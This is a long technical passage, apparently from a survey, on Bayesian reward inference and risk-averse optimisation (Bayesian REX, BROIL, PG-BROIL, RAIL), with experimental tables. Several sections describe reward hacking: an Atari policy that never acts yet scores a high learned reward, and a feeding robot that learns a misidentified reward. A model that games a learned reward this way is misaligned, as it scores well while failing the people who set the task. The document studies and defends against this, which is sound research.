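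Sixty-six comparisons are too few to train a good set of features from images, so Brown and colleagues also trained the network on other tasks. It had to identify the action taken between two frames, predict the features of later frames, estimate how far apart in time two frames were, and reconstruct the image. One of these tasks involves learning a small dynamics model from the demonstrations, but the sampler doesn't use that model. The rankings still mattered most. Without them, the policies scored 0 in the racing game Enduro and less than 200 in the shooting game Beam Rider. Adding the other tasks to the rankings improved the results in three of the five games.

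Freezing the features makes sampling fast, but the posterior then excludes uncertainty about them, so a missing feature is as hard to notice as it is with the 2017 bound.

Researchers have continued to use the last-layer approach. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) applies it to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard way to train language models on people's preferences, by treating the reward model's last-layer weights as random. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compares a last-layer posterior with a method that guards against every change in those weights up to a fixed size. For control tasks, *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) instead samples from a 200-dimensional subspace of all the network's weights.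 It updates the posterior after each new comparison instead of starting again, which made it over 40 times faster than last-layer MCMC.

### What rankings replace

Brown and colleagues compared Bayesian REX with standard Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning on 100 random 6-by-6 grids, which are small enough to run both methods. The figures are average policy losses, so lower is better.

| Data | Method | 2 demonstrations | 10 | 30 |
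|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal demonstrations | Standard | 0.044 | 0.020 | 0.006 |
| Ranked random trajectories | Bayesian REX | 1.779 | 0.019 | 0.006 |
| The same random trajectories | Standard | 3.512 | 2.791 | 3.158 |
| Optimal demonstrations, ranked above random trajectories | Bayesian REX | 0.051 | 0.040 | 0.034 |

Ten ranked random trajectories were as informative as ten optimal demonstrations. With only two, the ranking provides a single comparison, whereas the standard method also learns from every action the demonstrator could have taken but didn't. The standard method did badly on random trajectories because it assumes demonstrators mostly choose good actions. A version that learns from both good and bad examples did better, but its loss with 20 demonstrations was at least 0.843, compared with 0.006 for Bayesian REX.

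The last row shows a weakness of Bayesian REX. When all the real demonstrations are optimal, comparing them with random behaviour reveals little about how good behaviour differs from excellent behaviour. Brown and colleagues recommend the standard method when a few near-optimal demonstrations and a fast solver are available.

### One estimate for every sampled reward

A linear reward also reduces the computation needed to evaluate a policy. The policy's value under weights w is w·Φ_π, where Φ_π is its undiscounted feature expectations. Φ_π doesn't depend on w, so it can be estimated once and used for every sampled reward. If the rows of a matrix W are the sampled weights, the product WΦ_π lists the policy's value under each of them. Bayesian REX sorts this list and takes the value at the edge of the worst 5% as its lower bound. Unlike the 2017 method, it adds no margin for sampling error.

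A made-up game with two features, seconds survived and enemies hit, illustrates this. In one demonstration, the player survives 2 seconds and hits 2 enemies. In a better one, the player survives 4 seconds and hits 5. A policy that plays the game survives 5 seconds and hits 6 enemies on average, while a policy that does nothing survives 100 seconds and hits none. All three weight vectors below have length 1, as Bayesian REX requires, and β is 1.

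| Weights for survival and hits | Probability of the observed ranking | Value of playing | Value of doing nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8, 0.6 | 97% | 7.6 | 80 |
| 0, 1 | 95% | 6.0 | 0 |
| −0.6, 0.8 | 77% | 1.8 | −60 |

The prior excludes weights that give the lowest-ranked demonstration a negative total, but it allows all three rows. The sampler always accepts a move to allowed weights that make the ranking more probable. If the new weights make the ranking less probable, it accepts the move with a probability equal to the ratio of the ranking's new probability to its old one, so it would accept a proposed move from the first row to the third 79% of the time. The third row therefore remains plausible, even though it penalises survival.

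If all three rewards appeared equally often in the samples, doing nothing would have a higher mean than playing (6.7 against 5.1) but a far lower worst value (−60 against 1.8). The demonstrations are short, so they provide little evidence about the value of a second of survival, and a very long trajectory multiplies that uncertainty.

### Learning to play from mediocre demonstrations

Brown and colleagues tested Bayesian REX on five Atari games, hiding the score and the number of lives from the learner. They ranked the 12 demonstrations by the true score, so the preference labels contained no mistakes. They trained one policy on the average of the sampled rewards and another on the most probable reward. The table gives the range of the two policies' average scores. T-REX, an earlier method from the same group, finds the single reward that best fits the same rankings. GAIL can't use rankings,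 so it received ten demonstrations comparable to the best of the 12.

| Game | Best demonstration | Bayesian REX | T-REX | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 5,505–5,870 | 3,336 | 356 |
| Breakout | 32 | 391–393 | 221 | 0.3 |
| Enduro | 84 | 135–488 | 587 | 0.3 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 606–735 | 747 | 0 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 961–1,119 | 1,033 | 370 |

Both Bayesian REX policies beat the best demonstration in every game. A ranking can show which changes improve play, and a policy can then take those changes further than any demonstrator did. GAIL is trained to match its demonstrations, so it doesn't learn which changes would improve on them. In Enduro, training on the average reward led to a much better policy than training on the most probable reward, which suggests that a single reward can be a poor summary of the posterior.

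### Testing the lower bound on policies that do nothing

A learned reward is open to reward hacking, in which a policy collects a high learned reward without doing the intended task. Brown and colleagues tested whether the lower bound could expose this. For each game, they trained an agent on the true score and saved four versions of it, A to D, at increasing levels of training. They added a policy that never acts. The results for Beam Rider were:

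| Policy | Predicted mean | 5% lower bound | True score | Steps survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 17.1 | 7.9 | 481 | 1,373 |
| B | 22.7 | 11.9 | 703 | 1,413 |
| C | 45.5 | 24.9 | 1,829 | 2,390 |
| D | 57.6 | 31.5 | 2,587 | 2,965 |
| Do nothing | 102.5 | −1,557.1 | 0 | 99,994 |

The idle ship survives until the emulator times out. Better players had survived longer, so many sampled rewards are slightly positive at each step, and doing nothing has the highest mean return but by far the worst lower bound. Averaged over the 99,994 steps, the mean is about 0.001 per step and the bound about −0.016. Small differences among the sampled rewards at each step add up to a very large difference over the whole run.

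The test worked less well in Breakout, where the player bounces a ball to knock out layers of bricks. In this game, the idle policy never releases the ball. The table also includes the policy that Brown and colleagues trained on the most probable reward.

| Policy | True score | Predicted mean | 5% lower bound | Bound after two more rankings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.9 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| D | 41.2 | 13.9 | 6.2 | 17.1 |
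| Do nothing | 0 | 41.2 | 1.0 | −13.5 |
| Trained on most probable reward | 401.0 | 98.2 | −370.2 | 289.1 |

A user who chose by the lower bound would have preferred doing nothing to policy A, which did play the game, though weakly, and would have rejected the best policy as the riskiest. The best demonstration had scored only 32, and no demonstration had reached the top layers of bricks, so the rankings were consistent with breaking those bricks being bad.

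Brown and colleagues then ran the best policy and the idle policy once each. They ranked the best policy's run above the original 12 demonstrations and the idle policy's run below them, and sampled again. The new bounds put all the policies in the right order. But this fix required running both policies in the game, and someone had to suspect the idle policy first.

The failure was larger in the submarine game Seaquest, where the idle policy's lower bound was 842.5 and those of policies A to D were between 10.8 and 25.4. Adding one ranking of an idle trajectory lowered the idle policy's bound to −578.2. The predicted mean placed the idle policy above all four others in Beam Rider, Breakout and Seaquest, and the lower bound fully corrected this only in Beam Rider. In Enduro and Space Invaders, the mean had already placed the idle policy last.

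These failures are possible because the lower bound is low only when enough of the sampled rewards give the policy a low value. In Seaquest, at least 95% of the samples gave the idle policy a high value, so the bound was high too. The prior may contribute, because its condition on the lowest-ranked demonstration favours rewards that are positive on an ordinary step.

Brown and colleagues also tried an ensemble of five separately trained reward networks. Its lower bound ranked the idle policy below all four real players in every game. But in Beam Rider, Breakout and Seaquest, it ranked D, the most trained player, below A, the least trained. The ensemble was better at exposing this hack but worse at comparing policies that actually played.

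### Why a correct ranking is weaker evidence than coverage

The evaluation problem requires the bound to lie below the true value at least 95% of the time. To test this property, called coverage (distinct from the coverage of a log), researchers must count how often the bound holds across many problems with known rewards. Brown and Niekum did this for the 2017 bound on 200 grid worlds. The Atari experiments test only whether the bounds rank policies correctly.

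A set of bounds can be in the right order and still be much too high, since doubling all four bounds for Beam Rider's real players would leave their order unchanged. We also can't compare policy D's bound of 31.5 with its score of 2,587, because the sampler scales all the weights to length 1 and the resulting values are not in game points. The Bradley-Terry model depends only on differences between trajectories' totals, so the rankings don't determine the absolute level of those totals either.

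Ordering the four Beam Rider players is also an easy test. Their survival times have the same order as their scores, so a reward of 1 per step would rank them perfectly, but it would also rate doing nothing highest. Brown and colleagues noticed this effect in Space Invaders, where one of them recorded several styles of play. Hiding behind a barrier scored 0 points and had a lower bound of 39.0, while shooting only the aliens in the second and fourth columns scored 315 and had a lower bound of 25.9. When they compared only the first 600 steps of each recording, the order reversed, with bounds of 13.8 for hiding and 15.0 for shooting.

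Equal length doesn't always solve the problem. In another test, Brown and colleagues cut Beam Rider runs to 2,000 steps. The policy trained by Bayesian REX scored 649 and had a lower bound of 38.1, while an agent trained on the true score reached 2,135 but had a lower bound of 19.5. The bound was therefore higher for the policy optimised for the learned reward than for the one that played better.

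Optimisation can cause this even when a learned reward ranks recorded behaviour very accurately. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) trained single reward functions, rather than posteriors, on 52,326 comparisons for three simulated robot tasks. They then compared policies optimised for the learned reward with policies optimised for the true one.

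| Task | Accuracy on unseen pairs | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a person | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In all three tasks, the learned reward also gave the worse policy a higher score than the better one, so poor optimisation didn't cause the failures. In the feeding task, most recorded trajectories approached the mouth from the front. The network learned to reward a lower signed difference between the positions of the spoon and the mouth instead of a smaller distance, so the resulting policy moved the spoon towards the back of the person's head. The unseen pairs came from the same kind of trajectories as the training data, so they couldn't reveal the error.

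In *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026) measure coverage directly, but only on small problems. They compare methods that learn from demonstrations on 100 random 8-by-8 grids, counting how often a state's true reward lies inside a 90% credible interval, the range that should contain it with 90% probability. An MCMC method that samples the exact posterior achieved 88.8%, and their faster approximation achieved 90.1%. AVRIL, an older approximation, achieved 52.1%, so its intervals were much too narrow. Bajgar and colleagues also trained their method on two Atari games from raw images, but there they report scores and predictions of the expert's actions, not coverage.

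Zhou and Biyik test a related property called calibration. A model is calibrated if, for example, trajectories that it gives a 70% chance of being preferred are preferred 70% of the time. On a simulated walking task, their method had the lowest calibration error of the five they compared. They measured calibration on comparisons between recorded segments, and a model could predict these well but still be wrong about a policy that visits new states.

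Brown and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds are "only safe with respect to the assumptions that we make". The assumptions they list are good features, a sampler that explores the posterior quickly, and accurate preferences. They leave detecting missing relevant features to future work.

### The steps that still use the game

Brown and colleagues used the game for the other two steps, evaluating and optimising policies. They evaluated each policy by running it 100 times and averaging the feature totals. They optimised a policy by running proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, for 50 million frames of play with the learned reward. Shin and colleagues were therefore right in 2021 that the pipeline as a whole relied on a model or interaction, but its reward inference did not.

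The recorded human games are a partial exception, because their stored feature totals are enough to score them under every sampled reward. These scores give only the value of those trajectories, not the value of a policy, which might behave differently next time. The formula WΦ_π works with any estimate of Φ_π, and the section on estimating a policy's value from logged trajectories explains how to get one without rollouts.

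Zhou and Biyik optimised policies on logged data instead of in the game. They labelled each recorded state with the average of 100 sampled rewards, then used offline reinforcement learning. The resulting policies performed about as well as, or slightly worse than, policies trained on the true reward, though measuring their performance still required rollouts in the game.

Averaging the rewards discards the posterior's information about risk. PPO had the same limitation in the Atari experiments, where it maximised either the average or the most probable reward rather than the lower bound. Some other ways of combining uncertain rewards favour uncertainty. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) analyses a rule that averages e^(r/β) over the possible rewards r and then converts the result back into a reward, where β controls how closely the trained model must stay to the original.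 If a response is equally likely to have a reward of 0 or −2 and β is 1, its effective reward is about −0.57, which is higher than its mean of −1. Brown and colleagues left the opposite approach, optimising a policy for its lower bound, to future work.

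## Optimising for the worst plausible rewards (BROIL and PG-BROIL)

The lower bounds in the last two sections can be used to evaluate a finished policy, but not to find a better one. Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning (BROIL), which Brown and colleagues introduced in 2020, searches for the policy that does best under a mixture of the average plausible reward and the worst plausible rewards. It requires known transition probabilities and a small enough number of states. PG-BROIL, a 2021 successor, drops both requirements but has to run the policy throughout training.

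### Combining the mean and the tail

Let ψ(π, R) measure how well a policy π does under a reward function R, for example by its expected return. Each reward in the posterior gives a different value of ψ, so the policy has a whole distribution of values. BROIL looks for the policy that maximises

$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}[\psi(\pi,R)] + (1-\lambda)\,\text{CVaR}_\alpha[\psi(\pi,R)]$$

The user chooses α, which sets the size of the tail, and λ, which is the weight on the mean. An α of 0.95 refers to the worst 5% of rewards. At λ = 1 the solution is the policy that is best for the average reward and ignores risk, while at λ = 0 the solution depends only on the tail.

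Brown and colleagues expect the right setting to depend on the application. A self-driving car should treat an unfamiliar object in the road as a hazard, but an unfamiliar pattern on the floor poses less risk to a vacuuming robot. They also warn against ignoring the mean altogether, since a car optimised only to avoid unlikely disasters might never merge onto a busy highway.

The earlier bounds used value at risk (VaR), the edge of the tail. Finding the policy with the best VaR is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in general. CVaR is much easier to optimise, and a policy's VaR is always at least as high as its CVaR.

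### The linear program

A linear program maximises a weighted sum of variables under linear constraints, and standard software solves large ones quickly. To put BROIL in this form, Brown and colleagues search over occupancy measures instead of policies. A policy's occupancy measure u(s, a) is the discounted number of times it takes action a in state s. The policy's return under the i-th sampled reward is the sum of u(s, a)·r_i(s, a) over all states and actions, which is linear in u.

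The CVaR formula contains the shortfall max(0, σ − ψ_i), which is not linear. The usual remedy is to give each shortfall its own variable z_i. With p_i as the probability of the i-th sampled reward, the program is

$$\begin{aligned}\max_{u,\sigma,z}\quad & \lambda\sum_i p_i\psi_i + (1-\lambda)\Big(\sigma-\frac{1}{1-\alpha}\sum_i p_i z_i\Big)\\ \text{subject to}\quad & z_i \ge \sigma-\psi_i,\quad z_i\ge 0,\\ & \sum_a (I-\gamma P_a^{\top})\,u^a = p_0,\quad u\ge 0\end{aligned}$$

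Smaller shortfalls raise the objective, so each z_i ends up at σ − ψ_i or at zero, whichever is larger. (The appendix of the BROIL paper prints a plus sign before the shortfalls, which would reward them. The main text has the correct minus.)

The last line holds the flow constraints, and this is where the known transition matrix P_a enters. Written out for one state, they require

$$\sum_a u(s,a) = p_0(s) + \gamma\sum_{s',a'}P(s\mid s',a')\,u(s',a')$$

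In words, the visits to a state must equal the chance of starting there plus the discounted visits that arrive from elsewhere. Without this condition, the solution would put all its visits in the most rewarding state, even if no policy could stay there. Once the solver has found u, dividing u(s, a) by the total over all actions in state s gives the probability of taking action a in that state.

On a grid of 3,600 states, the program took about two minutes on a laptop, not counting the time to sample the rewards. In the BROIL experiment that used a demonstration, the rewards came from Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, which also needs the dynamics.

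### Absolute return and baseline regret

BROIL has two versions, which differ in the choice of ψ. The absolute-return version uses the policy's expected return, so it can work from a prior without any demonstrations. Brown and colleagues illustrate it with a factory whose machines pass through four stages of wear. At each stage, the factory can replace parts or do nothing. The cost of replacement is normally distributed. Doing nothing costs little on average, but its cost has a long tail that grows as the machine ages.

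Brown and colleagues drew 2,000 reward functions from this prior and defined the tail as the worst 1%. The best policy at λ = 1 never replaces anything, while at λ = 0 it replaces parts with some probability in the second and third stages and always in the fourth. Intermediate values of λ greatly improved returns in the tail and lowered expected return only slightly.

The cautious policy is partly random because both costs are uncertain, and dividing visits between two actions spreads the risk, much as an investor might hold two stocks. This makes sense for a factory with many machines, but it doesn't protect any single machine, which either gets new parts or doesn't.

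The baseline-regret version measures the policy's margin over the demonstrator:

$$\psi(\pi,R)=\rho(\pi,R)-\rho(\pi_E,R)$$

where ρ is expected return and π_E is the demonstrator's policy. With a linear reward, the second term is the sampled weights times the demonstrator's feature totals, which come straight from the recordings. It doesn't depend on π, so it makes no difference at λ = 1. At lower values it changes which rewards count as the worst.

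Brown and colleagues show the difference on a grid of white and red cells with an exit in the bottom right corner. A single demonstration stays on white cells until it reaches the exit, but it doesn't show what to do from the top right, where the shortest way out crosses red. The policy optimised for the average reward takes that shortcut. At λ = 0, with the tail set to the worst 5%, the absolute-return version still crosses one red cell, while the baseline-regret version avoids red.

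Made-up numbers show how two equally cautious settings can disagree. Suppose there are only two candidate rewards and no discounting:

| Reward per step | Shortcut (2 white, 1 red) | Detour (6 white) | Demonstration (6 white) |
|---|---|---|---|
| White −0.6, red −0.8 | −2.0 | −3.6 | −3.6 |
| White −0.1, red −1.0 | −1.2 | −0.6 | −0.6 |

The absolute-return version selects the shortcut, because its worst return is −2.0 and the detour's is −3.6. The detour's is lower because it crosses more white cells, which may also have negative rewards. The baseline-regret version instead measures returns relative to the demonstration. The shortcut's margins are then +1.6 and −0.6, while the detour's are both 0, so this version selects the detour for its higher worst-case margin.

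Any feature that the policy and the demonstrator encounter equally often cancels out of the margin, so uncertainty about it doesn't matter. The baseline-regret version therefore tends to imitate the demonstrator where the posterior is wide and depart from the demonstrator where it is narrow. It also doesn't penalise a policy for taking the same risks as the demonstrator, which makes it a poor choice for a user who doubts the demonstrator's judgement.

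### The worst 5% against the worst possible reward

Earlier robust methods, such as Syed and Schapire's game, optimise for the worst reward in a set, even if the demonstrations make that reward implausible. Brown and colleagues compared BROIL with a later method of this kind, which solves the game as a linear program. On the red-cell grid, the later method always avoided red cells, but it also tried to match the demonstrator's feature totals exactly. The resulting policy acted so randomly that it didn't always reach the exit quickly. Maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, a risk-neutral method that also matches features, behaved randomly too and sometimes crossed red cells.

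Both versions of BROIL had clearly better returns across the posterior than either alternative. The test favoured BROIL, because BROIL had optimised for that posterior and the experiment had no true reward to check against.

Worst-case methods do have the advantage of needing no probabilities. A 5% tail average is only meaningful if the posterior gives the dangerous rewards roughly the right weight. A catastrophic reward with a probability of 0.1% makes up a fiftieth of that tail. In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) therefore keep the worst-case approach but choose the set of rewards differently. They start from a proxy reward, an imperfect stand-in for the true one, and consider every reward that has a given correlation with it in the situations a reference policy visits. The reward can be arbitrarily bad in situations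 the reference policy never visits.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that such a broad set can make a policy too cautious, so they restrict it to weighted sums of known features. This gave the best worst-case results among such rewards, but the advantage shrank when the test rewards depended on features missing from training. The designer also has to choose the correlation, and Liu and colleagues know of no principled way to do so. Like PG-BROIL, their algorithm runs the current policy in every round of training.

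Brown and colleagues state that BROIL "does not guarantee safety" and that a system built on it can still make mistakes. The policy is robust only to uncertainty within the learned representation of the reward, and it may not match a person's idea of safe behaviour. BROIL also chooses the policy that scores best on one sample of rewards, so the CVaR calculated from that sample will tend to be too high. To get a bound, a user would have to evaluate the finished policy on fresh samples.

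### PG-BROIL's gradient

The linear program has a variable for every state and action, so it can't handle continuous problems. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (Javed, Brown and colleagues, 2021) replaces it with a policy gradient method. This represents the policy by a neural network with parameters θ and repeatedly changes θ slightly in the direction that raises the objective.

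Let v_i be the policy's expected return under the i-th sampled reward. The gradient of the mean is the average of the gradients ∇v_i, weighted by the rewards' probabilities. The CVaR term takes two steps. First, hold the policy fixed and find the best threshold σ\*. The CVaR formula is made of straight segments that meet at the values v_i, so it is enough to try each v_i and keep the best. Then hold σ\* fixed and differentiate. Rewards under which the policy does better than σ\* have no shortfall and drop out, and the rest contribute in proportion to their probability. Adding the two terms gives

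$$\nabla_\theta \approx \sum_i p_i\Big(\lambda+\frac{1-\lambda}{1-\alpha}\,\mathbf{1}[v_i\le\sigma^*]\Big)\nabla_\theta v_i$$

where the indicator **1**[·] is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. With λ = 0.8 and a 5% tail, a reward in the tail has a factor of 0.8 + 0.2/0.05 = 4.8, and every other reward has 0.8. The update is therefore an ordinary policy gradient that listens six times as closely to the rewards under which the policy currently does badly. As the policy improves on those, others may take their place in the tail.

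Each ∇v_i comes from the standard formula

$$\nabla_\theta v_i=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\,A_i(s_t,a_t)\Big]$$

in which the advantage A_i measures how much better the action is than the policy's average behaviour in that state, judged by the i-th reward. One round of training has four steps:

1. Run the current policy to collect a set of rollouts. **Needs interaction.**
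2. Score every rollout under every sampled reward, and average the scores to estimate each v_i. Needs neither a model nor interaction.
3. Find σ\*. Needs neither.
4. Combine the advantages with the weights above and update θ. Needs neither.

Like Bayesian REX, PG-BROIL uses one set of rollouts for all the sampled rewards. But it needs new rollouts in each round, because the formula averages over the current policy's behaviour. With Javed and colleagues' settings, 50 rounds of 4,000 steps take 200,000 steps of interaction, and the tasks with 800 rounds take 3.2 million. PG-BROIL therefore needs live interaction where BROIL needs a known transition matrix, and both methods fit how Shin and colleagues described safe methods in 2021.

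### When an uncertain shortcut pays

Javed and colleagues first tested PG-BROIL with a known prior. In one task, a point-mass robot heads for a goal and can either cross grey terrain or go around it. Crossing has an uncertain value b:

| Value of crossing, b | −500 | −40 | 0 | 40 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 5% | 5% | 20% | 30% | 40% |

The printed reward formula subtracts b, so the positive values would lower the reward. But Javed and colleagues describe crossing as favourable on average, so the positive values must raise the reward, and the calculation below treats them that way.

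Consider a single crossing and ignore the length of the path. The expected gain is −25 − 2 + 0 + 12 + 20 = +5. The worst 10% of cases are the −500 and the −40, which are equally likely, so their average is −270. Going around scores 0. Crossing therefore pays only if

$$5\lambda-270(1-\lambda)>0,\qquad\text{or}\qquad \lambda>\tfrac{270}{275}\approx 0.98$$

A tail weight of just 3% is enough to rule out the shortcut. In their own run, Javed and colleagues defined the tail as the worst 4%, which consists entirely of the −500 case and raises the threshold to 0.99.

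In the experiment, however, the robot only partly avoided the grey terrain at λ = 0.45. Path length probably explains much of the difference, because at every step the robot receives a penalty that grows with its distance from the goal. If the detour adds 100 to the total penalty under every reward function, the threshold for the worst 10% falls to 170/275, or 0.62. The same λ can therefore produce extreme caution in one task and moderate caution in another, depending on the scale of the rewards.

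Lower values of λ generally gave more cautious behaviour in this task and in two others, as intended. One of those two was CartPole, a standard benchmark in which a cart balances a pole. The reward was the cart's position times an unknown number between −1 and 0.2. Staying on the left gave the highest average reward, and staying in the middle was safest.

Training became unstable near λ = 0. In the point-mass task, the policy trained on CVaR alone (λ = 0) was no better than the λ = 0.2 policy on either the mean or the tail, and worse on at least one. Javed and colleagues suspect that the instability comes from the indicator function in the gradient, which abruptly switches a reward's extra weight on or off. They also tried the entropic risk measure, a smooth alternative to CVaR, and got similar results.

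### Learning from a handful of preferences

The remaining tests use Bayesian REX to infer the reward posterior from preferences. In TrashBot, a simulated robot should collect trash in a white area and keep out of the grey border. One of the researchers steered the robot to produce the demonstrations, and PG-BROIL received three comparisons between them. The reward features were being in the white area, being in the grey area and picking up trash.

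In Reacher, a two-jointed arm has to touch a target. The five comparisons contained no information about a red region that the arm had never entered. During training and testing, this region sometimes lay between the arm and the target.

The table gives means and standard deviations over 100 test episodes for each training run, with 10 random seeds for TrashBot and 3 for Reacher. RAIL is a version of GAIL that guards against randomness in outcomes, which the next section covers. "Best-fit reward" is a preference-based method that optimises the single most likely reward, while Bayesian REX optimises the posterior mean reward.

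| Method | TrashBot: pieces collected | TrashBot: steps in grey | Reacher: steps in red region | Reacher: steps at target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 3.4 ± 1.8 | 2.7 ± 6.2 | 11.3 ± 27.4 | 39.9 ± 62.3 |
| GAIL | 2.2 ± 1.5 | 3.7 ± 9.9 | 2.3 ± 1.7 | 5.1 ± 13.0 |
| RAIL | 1.1 ± 1.2 | 2.2 ± 6.9 | 2.1 ± 1.2 | 4.6 ± 27.0 |
| Best-fit reward | 2.6 ± 1.5 | 1.2 ± 2.7 | 28.4 ± 37.7 | 16.8 ± 30.4 |
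| Bayesian REX | 1.6 ± 1.3 | 1.2 ± 1.7 | 13.5 ± 35.0 | 94.5 ± 70.1 |
| PG-BROIL | 8.4 ± 0.5 | 0.1 ± 0.1 | 1.7 ± 7.2 | 102.0 ± 60.5 |

The TrashBot result resembles the idle ship in Beam Rider. In the demonstrations, time in the white area coincided with good behaviour, so the posterior mean rewarded it about as much as picking up trash. A robot could therefore score well under the mean by staying in the white area. But many of the sampled rewards gave that area a negative weight, so staying there scores poorly under them. Collecting trash scores well under nearly all the sampled rewards. Here the disagreement among rewards influences training, whereas in the Atari tests it only revealed the problem afterwards.

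The margin over the other methods is large, but the grey-area figure may be less stable than this result suggests. In a separate comparison with GAIL, using the same amount of interaction, PG-BROIL collected 9.2 pieces and spent 2.0 steps in the grey area (standard deviation 5.9).

In Reacher, PG-BROIL spent about as long at the target as Bayesian REX did. They differed in the red region, which had a positive weight in the mean reward by chance. The exact size of that difference is uncertain because there were only three seeds and the standard deviations were well above the means.

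The third task was the Atari game Boxing, with three comparisons and three seeds. The score is hits landed minus hits received. PG-BROIL averaged 23.9 (standard deviation 13.5), while the other five methods averaged between −15.0 and 1.7. The mean reward gave weight to landing hits but did not account for the risk of being hit while standing close to the opponent.

Javed and colleagues report the best λ they tried for TrashBot (0.8) and Boxing (0.3), and they used 0.15 for Reacher. They could identify the best values because they knew the true task, but a user who doesn't know the reward can't do this. The range from 0.15 to 0.8 is also too wide to help much in picking a default.

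The number of samples also matters. Javed and colleagues reduced each posterior to 20 rewards. If these are equally likely, the worst 5% in TrashBot is a single reward, so optimising the CVaR term there means optimising for the worst of the 20. This differs from the older worst-case methods because all 20 rewards come from the posterior and the mean has most of the weight.

### Successors and logged data

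The same weighted sum has since appeared in the training of language models. Yan, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs*, combine performance under a main reward model with the minimum over an ensemble of reward models. They give several reasons for not using the minimum alone. It tends to produce mediocre performance everywhere, and it depends heavily on which models are in the ensemble. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* derives a smooth scale between the two extremes from the entropic risk measure:

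$$\tilde r=-\beta\log\mathbb{E}\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big]$$

For the response in the last section with an equal chance of 0 or −2, the formula gives −1.43 at β = 1. This value approaches the minimum, −2, as β shrinks and the mean, −1, as β grows. The paper suggests using CVaR instead when the reward distribution has heavy tails.

This formula is more cautious than BROIL because it applies to one response at a time, while BROIL compares whole policies. Suppose one candidate reward gives two responses +1 and −1, and another gives them −1 and +1. The total is 0 under both candidates, so there is no risk under BROIL. Taking the lowest reward for each response separately gives a total of −2, as if a different candidate could be true for each response.

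Other recent methods look similar but address different problems. *RVPO* (Montero, Jurczyk and Dhingra, 2026) uses a soft minimum over several known reward signals, so that a good score for correctness can't hide a failure on safety. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a CVaR objective over a model's sampled responses, which addresses randomness in outcomes.

Interaction is also less of an obstacle for language models. When a model writes a response, the next state is the text so far plus one more token, so the dynamics are known and fresh rollouts need only computing time. Robots and hospitals lack this advantage, so their policies would have to be learned from logs.

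Several methods do part of this job. *Bayesian Risk-Sensitive Policy Optimization For MDPs With General Loss Functions* (2025) gives a policy gradient for CVaR over a posterior fitted to a fixed dataset, but the posterior is over transition probabilities and the loss is known. *Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief* (2026) also concerns uncertain dynamics. It criticises using the worst case over an ensemble of models as too conservative, and adapts how pessimistic it is to the data. *Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) comes closer by learning ensembles of both transition and reward models from logs and preferences, but it subtracts a penalty for uncertainty instead of optimising a tail average over a reward posterior.

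In principle, a user could estimate the transition matrix from logs and put it into BROIL's linear program. The solver would then favour policies whose returns the estimated matrix overstates. CVaR over rewards would not correct this, because the program would use the same faulty matrix to compute returns under every sampled reward.

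## Matching the demonstrator's tail risk

BROIL deals with uncertainty about the reward but not with random variation in returns. Even when the reward is known, a careful demonstrator may have acted mainly to avoid the worst runs. Feature matching and GAIL miss this because they compare averages. Later methods also try to match the lower tail of the demonstrator's returns. Two early ones, RAIL and RS-GAIL, have to run the learner's policy throughout training. A 2025 method needs only recorded demonstrations, but it works only on small problems, and its main form requires a known reward.

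### Equal averages, different tails

Suppose two drivers pass 20 crossings on every trip, and each failure to brake at a crossing has a cost of 1. The first driver fails to brake at exactly one crossing per trip, chosen at random. The second brakes at every crossing on 19 trips out of 20 and at none on the remaining trip. Each driver fails to brake 5% of the time at any given crossing, so they have the same occupancy measure and the same average cost of 1 per trip. But over the worst 5% of trips, the first driver's average cost is still 1, while the second driver's is 20.

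An occupancy measure doesn't show which actions occur on the same trip. GAIL produces a policy that decides independently at each crossing. If this policy matched the drivers' occupancy measure exactly, it would have a 5% chance of failing to brake at every crossing, and its average cost over the worst 5% of trips would be about 3.4, which is higher than the first driver's and lower than the second's.

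Lacotte, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2018), in *Risk-Sensitive Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, prove a related result for occupancy measures that are close but not identical. If the two measures are within a distance δ of each other, their CVaRs over the worst fraction α of outcomes can still differ by δ/α. For the worst 5%, a small mismatch in average behaviour can therefore become 20 times as large in the tail.

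### A tail penalty for GAIL (RAIL)

Santara, Naik and colleagues (2017), in *RAIL*, observed heavy tails in trained policies. They recorded 250 runs each of GAIL policies and their demonstrators on a simulated hopping robot and a simulated humanoid. On both tasks, very costly runs were more common under GAIL. Their method, risk-averse imitation learning (RAIL), adds a CVaR term to GAIL's objective:

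$$\min_\pi\max_D\;\mathbb{E}_\pi[\log D]+\mathbb{E}_{\pi_E}[\log(1-D)]-H(\pi)+\lambda\,\text{CVaR}\big[C_D(\tau)\big]$$

The first three terms are GAIL's objective. D is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that a state-action pair came from the learner, and H(π) is the policy's entropy, a measure of how random its choices are. In the new term, C_D(τ) is the total discounted cost of a trajectory, where the cost of each step rises with D. The CVaR is the average of these totals over the worst 10% of the learner's trajectories. Since the true cost is unknown, a trajectory counts as bad when it looks unlike the demonstrator's. The weight λ ranged from 0.25 to 0.75, depending on the task.

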